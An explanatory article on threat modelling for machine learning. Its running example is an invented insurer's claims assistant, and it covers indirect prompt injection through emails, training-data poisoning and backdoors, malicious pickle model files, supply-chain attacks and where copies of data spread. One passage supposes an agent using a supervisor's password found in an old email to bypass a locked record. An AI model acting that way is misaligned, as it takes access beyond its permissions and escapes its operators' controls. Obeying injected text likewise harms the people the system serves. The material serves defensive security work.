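# Security threat models for machine learning: where data lives, how attackers reach it, and how to plan a response

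## What is a threat model, and what are the parts of a machine learning system?

A threat model is a structured account of what is worth protecting in a system, who might attack it, how they could do so, and how its owners will respond. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A threat model for such a program has to cover the examples as well as the code, because anyone who can change what the program learns from may be able to change what it does.

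### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions, which Shostack (2024) sets out in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. A team asks "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?", then what it will do about those problems and whether it did the job well. Adam Shostack settled on the exact wording between 2006 and 2014. An older version, which opens with "What are you building?", appears in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, the introduction to Shostack's textbook.

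Asking what a team is "working on", rather than what it is "building", limits the analysis to what is changing now. "Building" suggests that the team must analyse the whole product, including parts that it finished years ago and can no longer easily change. But the narrower scope can miss some threats, which Shostack concedes in a footnote show up only when the pieces come together. Missing them can be serious in a machine learning system. A feature that reads email and a feature that edits a database may each look harmless to the team that made it, but together they let a stranger change the database by sending an email.

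"What can go wrong?" is deliberately loose, so that an executive or an intern can answer it without knowing the specialist checklists. For the third question, a team can choose to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else, for instance through insurance. The last question is whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens this to "a good enough job", which suits beginners, but Shostack objects that "good enough" is hard to define over the long run.

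An early worked example, *Threat modeling a machine learning system* from the security blog Embrace The Red, covers a small hobby program that recognises photographs of huskies. Microsoft's modelling tool proposed 96 threats, many of them repetitive, and the author chose nine to try as real attacks. The answers to the third question varied. The public interface had no defence against repeated guessing, because a limit on the rate of requests was planned but not yet in place. The author accepted the risk that someone might copy the model, which was unpublished only because the file was too big to upload. A company whose model had learned from medical records could hardly accept that risk. The right response to the same threat depends on what data the model learned from and who would be harmed.

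### What are we working on?

Take an invented insurer with 300 claims handlers (this and every other number about it is illustrative). It has an assistant, built on a language model, that reads claims files and incoming emails and answers the handlers' questions about them. The assistant can also update a case record, the database entry that holds the status of a claim and the sum to pay. Its parts, in the order in which data passes through them, are those of most modern systems:

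1. Data collection gathers the examples from which the model will learn.
2. Training adjusts the model step by step until its outputs fit those examples.
3. Weights are the numbers that the model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour.
4. Deployment puts the trained model on a server where people or other programs can use it.
5. Queries are the requests that users send to the deployed model.
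6. The retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which the system hands the model relevant passages before it answers.
7. An agent is a model that can call tools, such as email or a database, and act over several steps.

The insurer bought a model that a vendor had already trained on a vast amount of text, then trained it further on 200,000 closed claims, a step known as fine-tuning. Splitting the training this way is common with language models, and it means the insurer relies on data it never saw.

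The next step is to list the assets, which are the things of value that need protection. The insurer's assets include the claims files with their medical reports, the fine-tuned weights, the case records, and the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that the assistant uses to reach other systems. Security people usually consider three properties of each asset. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read it, so a leaked medical report violates confidentiality. Integrity means that it stays correct and that the system does what its owners intended, which a falsified payout violates. Availability means that it works when someone needs it, which is lost when the assistant hangs.

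The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. A trust boundary is a line where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter from No Starch Press, divides a typical AI product into three zones. The user's browser is a low-trust zone, and the interface that checks logins and passes on requests is a medium-trust zone. The databases and the model behind the interface are a high-trust zone, because the company controls them and can reasonably assume that their contents are accurate.

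That last assumption fails for the insurer, as the path of a single email shows. A claimant emails a repair estimate to the claims inbox, where it crosses a trust boundary because anyone who knows the address can send text there. The insurer's software then files the estimate in the retrieval store, inside the company's network. The estimate is still a stranger's document, and storing it doesn't make it more reliable. Weeks later, a handler asks the assistant about the claim. The question crosses another boundary between the browser and the assistant, where a login check confirms who is asking and which cases that person may see. To answer, the assistant pulls a passage from the estimate into the same stream of text as the question. The passage crosses a trust boundary at that point too, though no login page marks it and a network diagram would probably omit it.

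Then the assistant writes to the case record. This step turns the model's output into an action that can affect a payment, so the boundary between the model and its tools needs its own check, such as a rule that a handler must approve any change to a payout. Another boundary, which the email does not cross, separates the environment where engineers train the model from the live service. No Starch Press gives the experimental side low trust and the live side higher trust, because untested code or data should not reach customers. The vendor's model and the 200,000 closed claims both enter on the experimental side, and the claims are full of documents that claimants wrote.

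### Who might attack, and how

The standard vocabulary for attackers comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its March 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and records the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. NIST published a draft successor on 9 November 2026 that focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so the 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

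The goals match the three properties above, except that researchers in this field tend to say "privacy" where security engineers say "confidentiality". They use the term for leaks about the model itself (its weights or design) as well as leaks of personal data.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, have the model's weights but not its training data. White-box attacks assume a lot of knowledge, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

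The insurer should not take much comfort from a black-box label, because attackers can develop an attack at leisure on a model with public weights and then use it against a closed system. The taxonomy describes attack phrases that transfer between models in this way.

An attacker's capabilities are what they can access or change, and the taxonomy lists four for systems like the insurer's assistant. Training data control means inserting or changing some of the training examples. Model control means changing the model's weights, which may be possible through a vendor's fine-tuning service or because the weights are public. Query access means sending requests to the model and seeing its answers. Some services also return word probabilities, which give an attacker more information. Resource control means changing the documents or web pages that the model reads while it works.

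Query access and black-box knowledge often go together, but they describe different things. An engineer who has left the company may know the whole design and no longer be able to send a single query. The insurer can write its likely attackers down along these lines:

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant who wants a larger payout | Integrity: a false sum in the case record | Black-box | Resource control, through emails and attachments |
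| Thief with a handler's stolen password | Privacy: medical reports from many claims | Black-box | Query access |
| Dishonest engineer on the training team | Integrity: a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | White-box | Training data control and model control |
| Extortionist | Availability: an assistant too slow to use | Black-box | Resource control, through emails that set it long, pointless tasks |

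The claimant in the top row uses indirect prompt injection, in which text arrives in a document or email and the model receives it as data but follows it as an instruction. The handler unknowingly sets off the attack by asking an innocent question. Stronger passwords would not stop this attack because the claimant never logs in.

NIST lists attacks on predictive and generative systems separately. Predictive systems sort things into classes or estimate a number, while generative systems produce new content, such as text or images. Suppose the insurer also runs an older model that gives each claim a fraud score. That model is predictive, and the typical attack on it is evasion, where a fraudster adjusts the details of a claim until the score drops. The assistant is generative, and attackers typically target it through the text it reads.

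Many attacks, including the poisoning of training data, apply to both predictive and generative systems. The generative list adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting the model to produce something its owner has forbidden. This matters less for a claims assistant than the other three goals, though a handler might try it. The predictive list has its own attacker capabilities, including control over the inputs the model judges, which the fraudster uses. According to Vassilev and colleagues, predictive systems still made up most industrial uses in early 2025. An organisation that writes a threat model only for its chatbot may therefore be overlooking most of the machine learning it runs.

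### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Every attack in the table targets a machine learning system, which includes the model, its data and the software around it. The NIST taxonomy is narrower, covering attacks that exploit the way models learn from data but not break-ins at the underlying servers, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity. A defender needs the wider definition because the insurer loses the same weights whether a thief reconstructs them by querying the model or copies the file.

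An AI-enabled attack is an attack on any target in which the attacker uses AI as a tool. For example, criminals might clone the voice of the insurer's finance director and phone the help desk for a new password. This could work just as well against a company that had never bought an AI product. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), makes the same distinction. Its "Secure" heading covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI, and "Defend" covers using AI as a tool for the security team.

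The two kinds of attack require different defenses. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists supply chains, infrastructure and other dependencies under Secure. Under Thwart it lists deepfakes aimed at staff, fraud with generated content, and autonomous software agents that exploit vulnerabilities. For the insurer, Secure means knowing where its model came from and limiting what the assistant may write to a case record. Thwart means having the help desk call back on a known number before resetting a password, and having engineers fix software flaws before an automated attacker can find them. Neither set of measures does much to stop the other kind of attack. A single campaign can require both, as when a fraudster uses a language model to write the hidden instructions for the claims inbox.

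Some harm involves no attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, calls one form of it a "control incident" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies or controls. For example, the insurer's assistant might meet a locked case record, find a supervisor's password in an old email and use it to finish the job. The same act would not count if a claimant's email had told the assistant to do it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action produced by prompt injection as instructed.

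The two cases look identical to the handler, who sees only that a record has changed and that nobody in the office changed it. To tell them apart, the insurer needs a log of what the assistant had read before it acted. The insurer also has to know which case it is facing to choose the right plan, because it must shut out an attacker in one and only stop the agent in the other. NIST may divide its guidance along similar lines. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

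## What does machine learning add to the attack surface?

The insurer's mail server, database and login page have the same weaknesses as any other company's. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for design reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn that neglecting ordinary security makes attacks on a model easier. The assistant also has weaknesses of its own, most of which come from four ways machine learning differs from ordinary software.

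### Four differences from ordinary software

Because a model learns from examples, whoever supplies the examples shapes its behaviour. A ring of fraudsters could do this without breaking into the insurer's systems. If they filed inflated repair bills for years and the insurer paid them, the model fine-tuned on those claims may have learned that such bills are normal. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has already poisoned their training data and compromised whoever provides it. In one of their examples, a company collects oil futures prices from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into the website and feeds the company's model false prices without breaching the company's own network.

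A model's outputs can also disclose its training data. In an ordinary database, the insurer can set permissions on a medical report to stop a handler from opening it. A model retains traces of its training data in its weights, where nobody can set permissions on individual records, and everyone who queries the model gets answers from the same weights. A report that the insurer locks or deletes after training may therefore still influence what the model writes, and an attacker can sometimes recover parts of it.

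Language models receive instructions and data through one channel, so they can mistake data for instructions. In ordinary software, a web developer can prevent this by marking whatever a customer types into a form as a value, which the database will then never run as a command. Language models have no equally reliable safeguard, so any stranger whose words reach the assistant can try to use its permissions. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the US, cites a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot that let attackers extract data through the documents that guide its answers.

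Finally, faults in a model are statistical. An engineer can usually find and correct the line of an ordinary program that miscalculates a payout, but when a fraud model passes a forged invoice, the mistake comes from the combined effect of many weights. Engineers can retrain the model on that forgery, but a slightly different one may still pass, and retraining may change the scores of honest claims. The mistake is also hard to notice, because a wrong score looks like a right one and no error appears in the log. Marshall and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether the team could isolate contaminated data and return to an earlier version of the model. For the insurer, the more dependable repair is often outside the model, such as the rule that a handler must approve any change to a payout.

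### The supply chain

Most of the insurer's assistant came from outside the company, which is normal. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Of those surveyed, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties and 88.8% used open-source code. Each outside model, dataset or library gives an attacker a way in that does not start at the insurer's own network.

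Attacks through libraries are the most familiar kind. In late 2022, as Smith and Ingram recount, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to Python's public package index. It had the same name as a component that PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, kept in a separate index, and the standard installer gave priority to the public copy. The fake package collected usernames, system settings and files from the victim's home directory. The attack required no knowledge of machine learning beyond how its developers install software.

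A company that blocks outside access to its training data can still be exposed if the data comes from public sources, where outsiders may be able to change it before the company collects it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents gave outsiders no access to their training data, but one in ten of that group drew more than three quarters of it from public sources.

### Why loading a model can run code

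Loading a model file can run an attacker's code, depending on the file's format. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of saving almost any object. A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can import a function and call it. A legitimate file might call a function that reads weights into memory, but an attacker's file can call one that runs operating system commands. The commands run while the model loads, before anyone has used it, and with the permissions of whoever loaded it. SafeTensors, a format that the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids this risk by storing only the weights, which are numbers.

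A dataset in pickle format carries the same risk. A dataset in a plainer format can also be dangerous if the library that reads it has a flaw. Marshall and colleagues describe a hostile customer who uploads crafted training data to exploit such a flaw.

Pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Safer ways of loading pickle files exist, but they don't work for every model. PyTorch's restricted loader permits only a short list of functions, and it failed to load at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories examined. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load. The paper's method instead analyses each library's source code to work out which functions its models need, and allows only those. It blocked all 84 malicious models in a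 test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. About one harmless model in five still failed to load, and that kind of inconvenience leads people to turn safeguards off.

Other models need their own code because their design is unusual. To load one, the user sets an option that lets Python files from the model's repository run on the user's machine. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, counted 36,697 such repositories among the 2.1 million on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They also ran automated checkers over the code. One flagged 7.70% of these repositories, but more than three quarters of its findings concerned poor error handling. A second flagged 4.60%, mostly for unsafe loading of saved data. Both tools look for careless programming that an attacker might exploit, so their findings are not evidence of an attack.

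Methods for loading models can still be unsafe even when their makers promote them as secure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested such methods in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code of the attacker's choice. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, another machine learning library, whose files describe a model in a text format that many people assume can hold only data. The practitioners they surveyed tended to trust such settings because of how the makers described them.

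The same group then measured how often public model files contain an attack. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) loaded 77,974 files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025 and recorded how each interacted with the computer. Loading a model normally involves a narrow set of actions, so a file that contacts a remote server stands out. Their tool flagged 23 files, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Some opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

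That is about one file in 3,400. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers skipped very large files and those that needed extra software, monitored only the loading step, and did not try to catch files that hide malicious behavior when monitored. Their comparison with rival scanners also depends on what counts as malicious. On a set of 334 models, the tool made no errors by the researchers' own definition, but by the definition in earlier work it missed 21 of 80 malicious files, most of which only printed a message.

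One in 3,400 is a small risk for a single download, but an engineer on the insurer's training team might try dozens of models. Each one loads with that engineer's permission to read the closed claims.

### What STRIDE catches and what it misses

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft developed long before the current generation of AI, and its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. A team draws a diagram of its system and considers each kind in turn. For the claims assistant, the results might look like this:

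| Category | Meaning | What the insurer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Taking on someone else's identity | A thief logs in with a handler's stolen password |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An engineer alters closed claims before fine-tuning |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | A handler denies approving a payout, and the log does not show whether the handler or the assistant changed it |
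| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not have it | The assistant quotes a medical report from a case that the handler may not see |
| Denial of service | Using up the resources that a service needs | Emails with enormous attachments tie up the assistant |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more rights than one should have | A claimant with no account uses hidden text to make the assistant edit a case record |

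A team with no background in machine learning could find most of these. They could find even the last one from a good diagram, if somebody noticed that a stranger's text reaches a component that can write to the database.

The insurer's fraud model is a harder case for STRIDE, because each STRIDE category describes a broken rule. A fraudster who trims a repair bill until the fraud score drops has filled in the right form under a real name and touched nobody else's data, so it is difficult to say which rule they broke. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Adam Shostack writes that he would not generally expect STRIDE to lead analysts to such attacks without special training.

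In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani try to close the gap by redefining the security property behind each STRIDE category. They define availability as a model producing useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. Under this definition, a fraud-detection model that returns meaningless scores is unavailable even if its server is running.

This definition of confidentiality compares two models. One is trained on the full training set *f*, and the other on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one entry *e* swapped for a random entry *r*. The first model is confidential if someone who observes it can infer no more about *e* than they could from observing the second. For an insurer, *e* might be one person's claim, and the definition covers leaks that happen without any file leaving the company.

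Their definition of integrity is less helpful. It requires that no *unauthorised* outsider can change or add to the information a model uses. The insurer invites claimants to send documents, so a poisoned repair estimate from a genuine claimant would not violate it.

### Microsoft, Berryville and ATLAS

Several organisations have written threat models specifically for machine learning. Microsoft's guidance, by Marshall and colleagues, combines questions for a design review with a list of attacks. Most attacks have a severity rating, some countermeasures and a "traditional parallel" from ordinary security. The parallel for targeted data poisoning, for example, is a compromised computer that an attacker uses to stay on the network.

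Shostack welcomed the work but found very little in it about bias, while three of the eight questions about harm to customers concerned trolling or bad publicity. He also disputed a companion document's claim that an attacker needs no special privileges to change a diagnosis by adding noise to an X-ray image. He sketched the system on the Shostack + Friends Blog and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back to the clinic's store. He worried that a list of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before launch, and would rather ask "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" while the answer can still change.

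Shostack objected most sharply to Microsoft's advice to change "the way you view trust boundaries". He could not see what had changed, since a team should always have tracked where its data comes from. He is right in principle, but many teams would leave the training data and the retrieval store off the diagram, and the advice is useful if it gets them to draw both.

In January 2020, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, divided a generic machine learning system into nine components and listed 78 risks among them, along with ten that affect the whole system. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack found the list hard to use. Two of the risks to raw data, "data confidentiality" and "storage", overlap, and tampering with input data is labeled "trustworthiness". The list also mixes attacks, failures and legal consequences. He concluded that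 the work was more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one. The insurer could still check its own list against the 78 risks to see what it had forgotten.

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods and a counterpart for AI called ATLAS, which is organised around what attackers do rather than how engineers build systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes ATLAS as mirroring the structure of a classic cyber attack, with additions such as poisoning data, stealing models or datasets, and building a proxy model (a stand-in for the target on which an attacker can rehearse). An investigator at the insurer could use ATLAS to connect a burst of odd queries in March with a run of well-judged fraudulent claims in May, because the queries could have been used to copy the fraud model as an early step in the same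 attack. Microsoft's questions are more useful earlier, when the team is still deciding what to train on.

### How much of this is new?

Microsoft's column of traditional parallels suggests that much of the attack surface isn't new. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists eleven major attacks on AI systems and ties each to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so at least the harms are old. Many of the methods are old too. Attackers were impersonating software packages before anyone shared models, and according to Kellas and colleagues, the danger of loading untrusted pickle files has been public knowledge since 2011. For this part of the attack surface, the insurer can use controls it should already have, such as checking where files come from and opening them first on an isolated machine.

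The better argument that machine learning creates new security problems is that some familiar fixes no longer work. Developers can't fully separate commands from data in a language model, and deleting a record from the training data doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. A patch may make a model's mistake only slightly less frequent, which will be difficult for security teams used to fixing a flaw and closing the ticket.

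### Do attackers do what researchers study?

Much academic research on attacks relies on gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each detail of an input would move the model's output. An attacker who has the model's weights can use it to calculate the most effective change instead of guessing. At a research seminar in 2022, people from industry objected that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to check this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

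Researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few others that the researchers studied closely used decades-old tricks.

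Neither check could rule out gradient attacks. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector had classified with low confidence, and a well-calculated attack could have produced a high-confidence "harmless" result and so been left out. An attack appears in the incident database only if somebody noticed and reported it, and the database was not designed as a record of attacks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which draws on 1,130 of its incidents, notes that they cover harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in their paper than in its title, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

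Their argument about cost is stronger. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, the usual academic measure of an attack's cost, ignores the time that experts spend. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the top four security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. (An attacker who can now hand the work to an AI agent may face quite different costs.)

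Real systems also include more than a model. Facebook's spam detection had several layers that combined machine learning with other methods. The first layer blocked bulk attempts, and attackers got no immediate verdict to learn from.

Grosse and colleagues asked what companies let outsiders do. Each of the six attacks they considered was possible at some companies, but researchers had often assumed too much access. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, but few respondents took that much of their data from public sources. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one. The attacks in most black-box papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Companies more often allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or unlimited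 queries.

These answers date from mid-2023 and describe what practitioners believed about their own systems. The researchers avoided recruiting people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their figures are more relevant to the insurer's fraud model than to its assistant.

Newer work has narrowed the dispute without settling it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it freely, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for evidence of what attackers actually do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a point that matters more to defenders, which is that an attacker without gradients can make random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and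 repeat. This is much the same strategy with more guesswork, so a model can be easy to evade even if no attacker ever computes a gradient. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found cases of both evasion and poisoning.

The best-documented attacks of recent years are on the supply chain. Smith and Ingram report more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and others that exploited the same pickle weakness a year later. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found a fivefold rise in the rate of malicious uploads in a year. But these attacks are also the easiest to document, because the evidence is in a public file that anyone can examine, while a company that discovers poisoned training data has little reason to announce it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners worry most about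 poisoning and model theft, while most research on attacks concerns evasion. Nobody has counted attacks well enough to tell whether practitioners are worrying about the right ones.

The insurer still has to set priorities. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a questionnaire for scoring how feasible each attack is for one attacker at a time. A claimant can easily send documents and resubmit a claim, but has no access to the weights. On that basis, the insurer should first control which model files its engineers load and what the assistant may do with text from strangers. For the fraud model, limiting how often claimants can revise and resubmit a claim would probably achieve more than a defence against gradient-based attacks.

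## Where does the data in a machine learning system live?

A company copies its data many times to train and run a model, and some of the copies look nothing like the original. A security team that guards only the original database leaves most of the copies unprotected.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends that companies keep lists of their datasets, model files, prompts and software dependencies. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) sorts a system's assets into five layers (data, software, storage, servers and network) and counts passwords and keys as data, alongside datasets and models. Both inventories group assets by type. An insurer that has to find every trace of one person's medical letter also needs a list of the places where data is kept, because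 the same letter can be in a dataset, a prompt and a model file at once.

### Following one letter

In March, a claimant with a back injury emails a surgeon's letter to the insurer's claims inbox, and software files it in the claims database. (The route and dates are illustrative.) The inbox and database are the source systems, where data first enters the company and where staff go for the authoritative version.

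That night, an automatic job copies the database into a data lake, a large store where a company pools data from many systems for analysis. The claims database has rules about which handler may open which case, but the copy often lacks them. An analyst who isn't allowed to open the claimant's case in the database may be able to read the letter in the lake.

Meanwhile, the insurer prepares the letter for its assistant. Software splits the text into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that lets the retrieval store find passages with similar meanings. The insurer runs its own language model but pays an outside provider to compute the embeddings, so the full text also goes to that company. According to NHI Management Group's *Vector database exposure is turning AI data stores into breach paths*, retrieval stores often hold the original text and details about it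 alongside the embeddings. The assistant needs that text to answer questions.

In April, a handler asks the assistant whether the claimant can return to work. The system puts two passages from the letter into the prompt, and a cache keeps the result for a day to answer the same question faster. A log records the prompt and the output. The insurer needs this log for investigations, but it also contains another copy of the claimant's medical information, which engineers can read even though they have no permission to see the case.

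The assistant then saves the note "cannot lift more than 5 kg, reassess in September" to its memory, a store that an agent keeps between sessions. The note contains much of the private information in the surgeon's sentences without repeating any of them. The assistant also emails a physiotherapy clinic to book an assessment and quotes the diagnosis, which leaves the text in a sent-mail folder and in the clinic's inbox.

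The assistant uses a stored credential to send that email. Credentials belong on the list because anyone who controls the agent can reach whatever those credentials unlock, sometimes without seeing them. Researchers at the security company Intruder found an unprotected server running Flowise, a tool for building agents. The server listed many saved credentials but hid their values. An attacker could still have tried to extract data through the agent's tools, which use those credentials.

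A different handler, confused by the surgeon's terminology, pastes the letter into a free chatbot from a personal account and asks for a plain explanation. The letter is now in the chat history of a service the insurer has not approved. The insurer has no contract with this service, no administrator's account on it, and probably no record of what the handler pasted, so this is the copy of the letter the security team is least likely to know about.

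When the claim closes in June, the letter becomes training material. The insurer sends copies of a sample of closed claims, including this one, to a labelling contractor. The contractor's staff mark each claim with the answers a model should learn, which might include the type of injury or whether the documents justify the payout.

The insurer's processing workers are the servers that prepare data and run the training calculations. They convert the scanned letter to text and leave temporary files behind. When many workers train a model together, they also exchange gradients, which indicate how to adjust each weight to fit the examples better. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists gradients among the assets to protect, along with raw data, labels and audit logs. In one common arrangement, all workers send their gradients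 to a central server, so private data can leak there. In another, the workers combine the gradients among themselves without a permanent central server. If the model is too big for one machine, the workers also exchange intermediate results computed from the text.

Who can see this traffic depends on who takes part. Conventional training often stays within one organisation, so in the insurer's case, engineers and perhaps the cloud company's administrators would be able to see it. In federated learning, where several parties train a shared model and each keeps its own data, the updates pass between parties that only partly trust each other.

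The letter ends up in two training sets. The fraud model's set includes only a few details from it, such as an injury code and the number of weeks off work, stored as entries in a table. The assistant's fine-tuning set includes the whole text once the insurer adds newly closed claims to the original 200,000. Training then leaves traces of the text in the weights and in the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save partway through so that they can resume after a crash. A single run may leave dozens of checkpoints, and engineers have little reason to delete them.

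Finally, the nightly backup copies most of the insurer's own systems, with the letter in each.

The table lists all fifteen places. Its entries describe a typical setup, and some will vary with how a company configures its systems.

| Location | What it holds | Who can usually read it | Who can write to it | Does deleting the original remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source systems | Original | Handlers, administrators | Handlers, and anyone who emails the inbox | Yes |
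| Data lake | Copy | Analysts and engineers from several departments | Copying jobs, engineers | Only if the copying job also passes on deletions |
| Labelling contractor | Copy, plus new labels | The contractor's staff and perhaps its suppliers | The contractor's staff | No |
| Processing workers | Temporary copy, plus gradients | Engineers, cloud administrators | Engineers, through the code they run | No, but temporary files should go when the job ends |
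| Training set (fraud model) | Derived figures | Data scientists | Data scientists | No |
| Weights and checkpoints | Derived | Engineers; users see only the model's answers | Training team | No |
| Fine-tuning set (assistant) | Copy | Training team | Training team, and claimants through their documents | No |
| Embeddings and retrieval store | Derived numbers, plus a copy of the text | Administrators, and handlers through the assistant | Indexing software, and anyone who emails the inbox | Only if the store updates itself from the source |
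| Caches | Copy of recent prompts and answers | Administrators | The software that runs the assistant | No, but they expire quickly |
| Prompt and output logs | Copy, plus derived answers | Engineers, security staff | The software that runs the assistant | No, until they expire |
| Agent memory | Derived notes | The agent, administrators | The agent, under the influence of whatever it reads | No |
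| Connected tools and their credentials | Copies in messages and records; original credentials | Anyone with access to the tool | The agent, staff | No |
| Outside providers | Copy | The provider's staff and subcontractors | The provider | No |
| Unapproved AI services | Copy | The employee, the service's staff | The employee | No |
| Backups | Copy of most of the above | Backup administrators | Backup software | No, until they expire |

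### What a deletion request misses

In November, the claimant asks the insurer to delete the letter, which we assume no law requires the insurer to keep. A clerk removes the attachment from the case and the email from the inbox. Overnight, the retrieval store updates from the claims database and drops the letter's passages and embeddings. The processing workers and the cache no longer hold copies, because the workers cleared their temporary files after each job and the cache expired in April.

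An ordinary deletion request leaves the letter in eleven of the fifteen places it reached: the data lake, the contractor's files, the fraud model's training set, the weights and checkpoints, the fine-tuning set, the prompt logs, the agent's memory, the connected tools, the outside provider's systems, the handler's chatbot account and the backups.

The letter will be deleted automatically from two of the eleven places, because the insurer keeps backups for 90 days and prompt logs for a year. Restoring an old backup before it expires would bring the letter back, though. The provider may have deleted its copy on its own schedule, but the insurer can't check. The letter stays in the other places until somebody removes it.

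The data lake causes the most problems because its nightly job adds new and changed records but never removes any, and engineers build each new training set from it. If they removed the letter from the fine-tuning set but left it in the lake, the next build would put it back.

Derived data is hard to find, because a search for the file's name or the surgeon's won't turn up the agent's note about lifting. The dependable way to remove the letter from the model's weights is to go back to a version from before the letter arrived and retrain without it, which few companies would do for one letter. The insurer depends on other people to delete copies outside the company. A contract may oblige the contractor to delete its copy, but only the handler can clear the chatbot account, and the insurer must first learn that the account exists.

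### Data that its owners had overlooked

Few companies can assume that none of this applies to them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that 90% of cloud environments run their own AI software and 81% use AI services managed by a provider. Wiz is a cloud-security company that searches the internet for exposed data, and it found two of the best-known cases. Most others who find such cases are in the same business. They benefit from publicising their findings, which involve data that any stranger could reach. Data misplaced within a company's own network, where only employees might see it, rarely becomes a public case.

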